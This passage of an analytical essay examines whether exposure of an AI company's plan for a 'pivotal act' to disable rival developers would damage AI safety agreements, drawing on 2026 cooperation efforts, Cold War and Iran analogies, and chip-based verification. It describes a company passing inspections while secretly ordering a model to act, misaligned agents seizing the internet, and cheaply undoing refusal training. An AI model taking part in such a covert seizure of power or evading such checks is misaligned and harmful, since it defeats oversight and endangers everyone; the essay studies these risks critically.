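Closing the careful company would barely lower the risk, because it contributed so little. If the other companies' yearly risk then rose from 4% to just above 4.3%, the world would be in more danger than before the closure. That could easily happen if they had relied on the closed company's safety research, or had been careful partly to keep up with it. Its researchers might join the other companies and make them safer, but its customers and computing power would also help those companies grow.

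This calculation assumes that the company was careful. But a company planning a pivotal act might be reckless in the way Critch feared, and attempt the act with an AI it did not fully understand. If its yearly risk was 4%, like each of the others', closing the company would lower the total from 15.1% to 11.5%. The risk from each of the others would then have to rise to about 5.3% to cancel the benefit. A government that shut down such a company could make everyone safer, even if the company had published the best safety research in the field.

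The Pentagon dispute gives some support to the worry about careful companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Losing government customers cost Anthropic money and worried its investors, but it kept developing AI.

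The dispute also makes it doubtful that emergency powers would slow AI development. Hegseth wanted to use the Defense Production Act to remove limits on Claude. A government that took control of a disgraced company's AI might decide that the technology was too useful to switch off, and give it to the military or another developer. Officials who agree with Bessent that America cannot pause would have a strong reason to replace the company's leaders and keep its project running.

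The response would depend largely on what was exposed. A leaked memo would show that one company has dangerous intentions, so the natural response would be to punish that company. An attempt that nearly succeeded would also show that AI has become powerful enough to disable an entire industry and that another developer could try the same thing, which would give officials a much better reason to regulate all developers. It could also convince them that their country needs such a weapon.

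Even if exposure led to strict rules for every developer, that would not be a good reason to plan a pivotal act. Critch's alternative is to show new capabilities to outsiders who can press for regulation. This gives the government the same warning about what AI can do without the company committing a crime, so the company could stay in business and help write the rules.

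## Whether exposure would close the way to agreements and treaties

No government can slow AI development worldwide by regulating only the companies in its own country, so a cooperative approach eventually needs other countries to take part. Several efforts at wider cooperation had begun by late 2026, but none had produced a binding international limit on AI. The damage from an exposed plan depends partly on how much these efforts were likely to achieve if the plan had not been exposed.

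### Cooperation at the end of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the companies building the most advanced AI models published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,386 signatures. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They think the world may need "the option to buy time", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever all signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too, which helps in a trust dilemma. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials,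 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
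3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". By November the evaluators had started work at Anthropic. But in his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. His plan is therefore far weaker than the worldwide halt MIRI wants.

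On 9 November, nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call, whose text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to work on common methods for evaluating models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The United States and China did not sign. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. Developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them a lot of discretion.

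The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a larger group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain will lead the G20, which includes both the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four things the compact should guarantee: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further on 23 November, calling on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*,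 2026).

The main obstacle to a treaty slowing AI is in Washington. Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not join one, and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If that view determines American policy, such a treaty already has very little chance, and an exposed plan can't reduce that chance much.

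The administration has been more flexible about measures short of a pause. In September it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary pledge AI leaders signed at the White House that month also covers audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) adds that the White House was considering making the pledge binding. Governments were therefore starting to set up what a later treaty could use, such as evaluators, incident reports and a hotline to Beijing. A scandal could easily wreck arrangements this new, since hardly anyone would face consequences for leaving them.

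### What safety-minded people contribute

Much of this activity began with warnings from people in or close to the companies. Two days before Burnham announced his plans, he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research. He had also consulted the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

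If one of those chief executives later turned out to have been planning to disable his competitors, Burnham's officials would have to review everything he had told them and ask which parts had served the plan. The institute's warnings would remain more credible, because it has its own test results and no products to sell. But it still needs companies to give it their unreleased models, and foreign governments might question its independence.

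Governments also depend on technical advice, and few people outside the leading companies know how to evaluate the most advanced models. Many of those who do used to work there. Their advice matters most for the equipment a strong agreement would need, such as a mechanism that can shut down a data centre in an emergency. That mechanism is also what somebody planning a pivotal act would most like to control. After an exposure, China would have good reason to reject any shutdown mechanism that the company's engineers had helped design. Other experts could check the design for hidden weaknesses or start again, but either would take time.

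The third contribution is the example Anthropic set by letting evaluators in before anyone required it, which gave governments some evidence that a leading company can accept outside scrutiny and stay in business. Sceptics already see such gestures differently. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to entrusting him with so much power. If a plan for a pivotal act were exposed, many undecided people would conclude that Karpf had been too generous and that the company's earlier restraint was cover for the plan.

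The damage to this example would depend on who discovered the plan. If a journalist found it after the embedded evaluators had noticed nothing, embedded evaluation would look useless. If the evaluators found it themselves, governments would have a strong reason to demand evaluators at every company. The exposure could then discredit one developer but strengthen the case for embedded evaluation, which Amodei considers the key to verifying any slowdown.

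### A spy plane, a computer worm and an air campaign

States have often caught each other in secret or one-sided operations during or shortly before negotiations. Exposure was followed by a failed summit in one well-documented case, an agreement some years later in another, and the departure of inspectors in a third.

On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. Two weeks later, the leaders of both countries were due to meet the leaders of Britain and France in Paris to discuss Berlin and disarmament. American officials claimed that a weather research plane had strayed off course. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then revealed that he had the pilot alive. He offered President Eisenhower a way out by suggesting that he might not have known about the flight, but Eisenhower took responsibility. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology.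 Eisenhower said the flights had stopped but refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed almost as soon as it began.

The Soviet government had tracked U-2 flights on radar since 1956 and had protested to Washington about them, so Khrushchev learned little about American intentions from the wreckage. But once the flights were public, he would have looked weak if he had carried on as before. A foreign government that quietly discovered an AI company's plan might likewise keep negotiating, then walk out when a newspaper published it.

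The two countries signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, just over three years after the summit failed. Nobody can say how much the U-2 flight contributed to that delay, because they disagreed sharply about Berlin and inspections before it and went through crises over Berlin and Cuba after it. They reached a deal by choosing rules that required little trust, banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on inspections.

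Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, offers the most encouraging evidence that cooperation can survive exposure. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010. Two years later, The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had created it, though neither government has officially admitted this. American and Iranian officials nevertheless met secretly in Oman within weeks of that report. Iran reached an interim deal with the United States and five other powers in November 2013, and a full nuclear agreement in July 2015.

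The sabotage did some damage in the meantime. In September 2012, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" had infiltrated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites. Iran also kept adding centrifuges, and by late 2013 it had installed roughly 19,000, about twice as many as when researchers found the worm.

Iran's leaders negotiated despite the Stuxnet sabotage because they badly wanted relief from economic sanctions, and a new president, Hassan Rouhani, had campaigned on getting it. They had also regarded the United States as an enemy for three decades, so the sabotage did little to change their view of it. A company that governments had treated as an unusually responsible partner would have more trust to lose. The 2015 agreement broke down after President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, but his complaints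 were about its terms and had little to do with Stuxnet.

Inspectors fared worse after the 2025 attacks on Iran. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its scientists and commanders on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian officials were due to hold another round of nuclear talks. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. Three days later, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The suspension became law on 2 July, and the agency's remaining inspectors soon left. In September, Iran and the agency agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran renounced the agreement in November, after European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions and the agency's board had criticised Iran again. The agency could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

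Iranian politicians were angry that the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had no part in the attacks on Iran, did not condemn them. They also accused the agency of giving the attackers an excuse by criticising Iran the day before the attacks began. Evaluators and safety institutes could face a similar reaction if an American company attacked Chinese data centres. China might expel them, or refuse to admit them in the first place, because the attacker could have used their reports on its AI projects.

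All of these operations went beyond planning. A leaked memo would probably harm diplomacy less than a downed aircraft or a bombed laboratory, but a failed pivotal act could do as much harm as the 2025 strikes. However, Iran had reduced its cooperation with inspectors years before those strikes, so they ended an arrangement that was already weak.

How long recovery took may matter more than the fact that it happened. The test ban came three years after the failed summit, and the Iranian agreement five years after researchers found the worm. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a group of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet in 6–12 months. He thought even one or two extra years for safety research would greatly reduce the danger. If he is roughly right, a three-year delay could do as much harm as a permanent breakdown.

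### How a company differs from a state

A government can disown a company whose plan is exposed. A president who knew nothing about the plan could say so truthfully, have the company's executives prosecuted and offer other countries access to the evidence. Eisenhower could not credibly have punished the people behind the U-2 flights, because he had approved them. Two governments could also negotiate over AI without the company, because its competitors can supply the technical advice, whereas the Soviet Union could not have signed a test ban without the United States.

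Foreign governments may not accept that the company acted alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that these governments may see close links between American companies and the American state even where few exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated this as part of American state power. The Pentagon has since awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its later quarrel with Anthropic might help persuade Beijing that the companies and the state are separate. But a plan to disable every rival would also have disabled China's AI and left an American company in charge, and Chinese officials could easily imagine Washington wanting that result.

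The company would also find it harder to make amends than a state would. The United States could offer Iran relief from sanctions, and Eisenhower could stop the U-2 flights. A private company has nothing comparable to give a foreign government, apart from the AI. Its government would have to reassure other countries, even though it might have known nothing about the plan.

### Whether verification can replace trust

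Hostile states have signed agreements before, and the 1963 test ban suggests they can do so when each side is able to check the other's compliance. In the trust dilemma, good checks reduce how much trust each side needs before it holds back. A defender of pivotal acts could therefore argue that a loss of trust hardly matters, since any serious AI treaty would rely on inspections anyway.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, examines what those inspections could look like for AI development and use involving thousands of advanced chips. It concludes that states could eventually use six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. Such a device might, for example, record samples of a data centre's work so that inspectors could check them against the owner's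 declarations. The other three methods rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

Using several methods together makes up for weaknesses in each. If each method has a 50% chance of catching a violation and the methods fail independently, three of them would all miss it 12.5% of the time, and all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and real failures would overlap to some degree, since a government determined to cheat might both intimidate whistleblowers and tamper with monitoring devices at the same data centre.

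Governments could not use all six right away, because developers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one family of chip-based controls might still need "several years" of development. The methods that rely on people need no new hardware, so governments could start with those. Anthropic's evaluators are an early version, but the company invited them and could presumably ask them to leave. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would need rights that the host could not withdraw so easily.

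If exposure came before the monitoring devices were ready, negotiators would have to rely on people when trust in them was lowest. Each government would closely check where the other side's inspectors used to work. Verification reduces the need to trust a rival, but the parties still have to trust whoever does the verifying, as Iran's quarrel with the IAEA showed.

Chips are also much easier to check than intentions. Patell and Guest, drawing on Baker and colleagues, write that a suspicious government would want to know both that the AI systems it has been told about cannot or will not be used against it, and that there are no powerful systems it hasn't been told about. Confirming that nothing is hidden could require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. A system may also change after inspectors have examined it, because anyone with its weights, the numbers that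 determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

A company preparing a pivotal act could pass many of these checks. It could declare every chip and every model, then secretly order one of those models to carry out the act. How much this matters depends on the agreement. Under a treaty that stopped everyone from building AI powerful enough for a pivotal act, a company's secret ambitions would be harmless because it would lack the means. Under the slower pace Amodei proposes, companies could still reach that level of capability, but later and with better safeguards. Other countries would then have to care about what the leading company, or its government, intended to do with it.

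### How a leading state could show restraint

Patell and Guest examine this problem for states, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They want to prevent a preemptive attack by a rival that expects AI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which is the power to get its way in every kind of conflict indefinitely. It is unclear whether AI could provide such an advantage.

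Promises alone are unlikely to reassure a rival, because a government that planned to dominate everyone would make the same promises. Patell and Guest therefore examine signals that require a sacrifice from the sender, using a classification from international relations research.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public commitment that would embarrass the government if it broke it | Victory could be worth far more than a good reputation |
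| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base in an allied country | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Assets held in escrow by a third party | The sum might have to be enormous |

Sunk costs fail to show that a government is restrained, because any amount that would deter an aggressive government would also deter a restrained one. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a restrained government, which only wants safety, and 50 to an aggressive one, which also hopes to rule the world afterwards. Both would spend 8 to avoid the attack, so spending it wouldn't show which kind of government was doing so. If the required amount were 30, only the aggressive government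 would spend it.

Two further difficulties affect every kind of signal. One, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The other, the type shift problem, is that a government can be sincere when it makes a promise, but its successor, or the same people after experiencing overwhelming power, can want something else.

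An exposed pivotal act would make the type shift problem worse. Officials abroad would have an example of people who set out to protect humanity, said so for years, and then decided to overpower everyone else. They could reasonably doubt that American politicians would resist the same temptation.

Patell and Guest also consider guarantees that would make trampling impossible, for example by building AI that reliably refuses to help with it. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies a similar idea domestically in its ban on seizing illegitimate power. But nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse such requests reliably, or how to prove to a rival that it will. An AI that helps only with ordinary research could also still contribute to a weapon.

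They are more hopeful about a world in which rivals are unsure what will happen. A rival has to believe three things before it fears being trampled: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use that advantage to trample it. Suppose that China puts these at 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming that the ones before it are true. China's estimate of the overall danger is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. If China would risk a preventive war only above 10%, it holds back.

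Now an American company's plan for a pivotal act comes out. China suspects that the government was involved and raises the last figure from 30% to 80%. This raises the danger to 16%, well past the point where China would consider an attack. To bring it back under 10%, the United States would have to get the last figure below 50%. It would not need to win China's full confidence, which is why Patell and Guest think several imperfect measures together might be enough. All these numbers are invented for illustration. A plan that looked close to working would also raise China's other two estimates.

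Regular diplomacy could help, since repeated contact gives a rival new evidence about whether intentions are changing. The government could use the new hotline to explain early on what the company had done and how it was responding. But Patell and Guest regard private assurances as cheap talk, and after an exposure China would want stronger evidence.

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, which a government planning to build a bomb soon would have been reluctant to do. The American government could take a similar step by seizing the AI that the company had meant to use and letting international inspectors watch officials delete it. That would persuade rivals more than a fine or a prison sentence, because a government that secretly wanted the AI would be reluctant to delete it. But an AI model, unlike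 a reactor, can be copied in minutes, so the inspectors could not be sure that no other copies remained.
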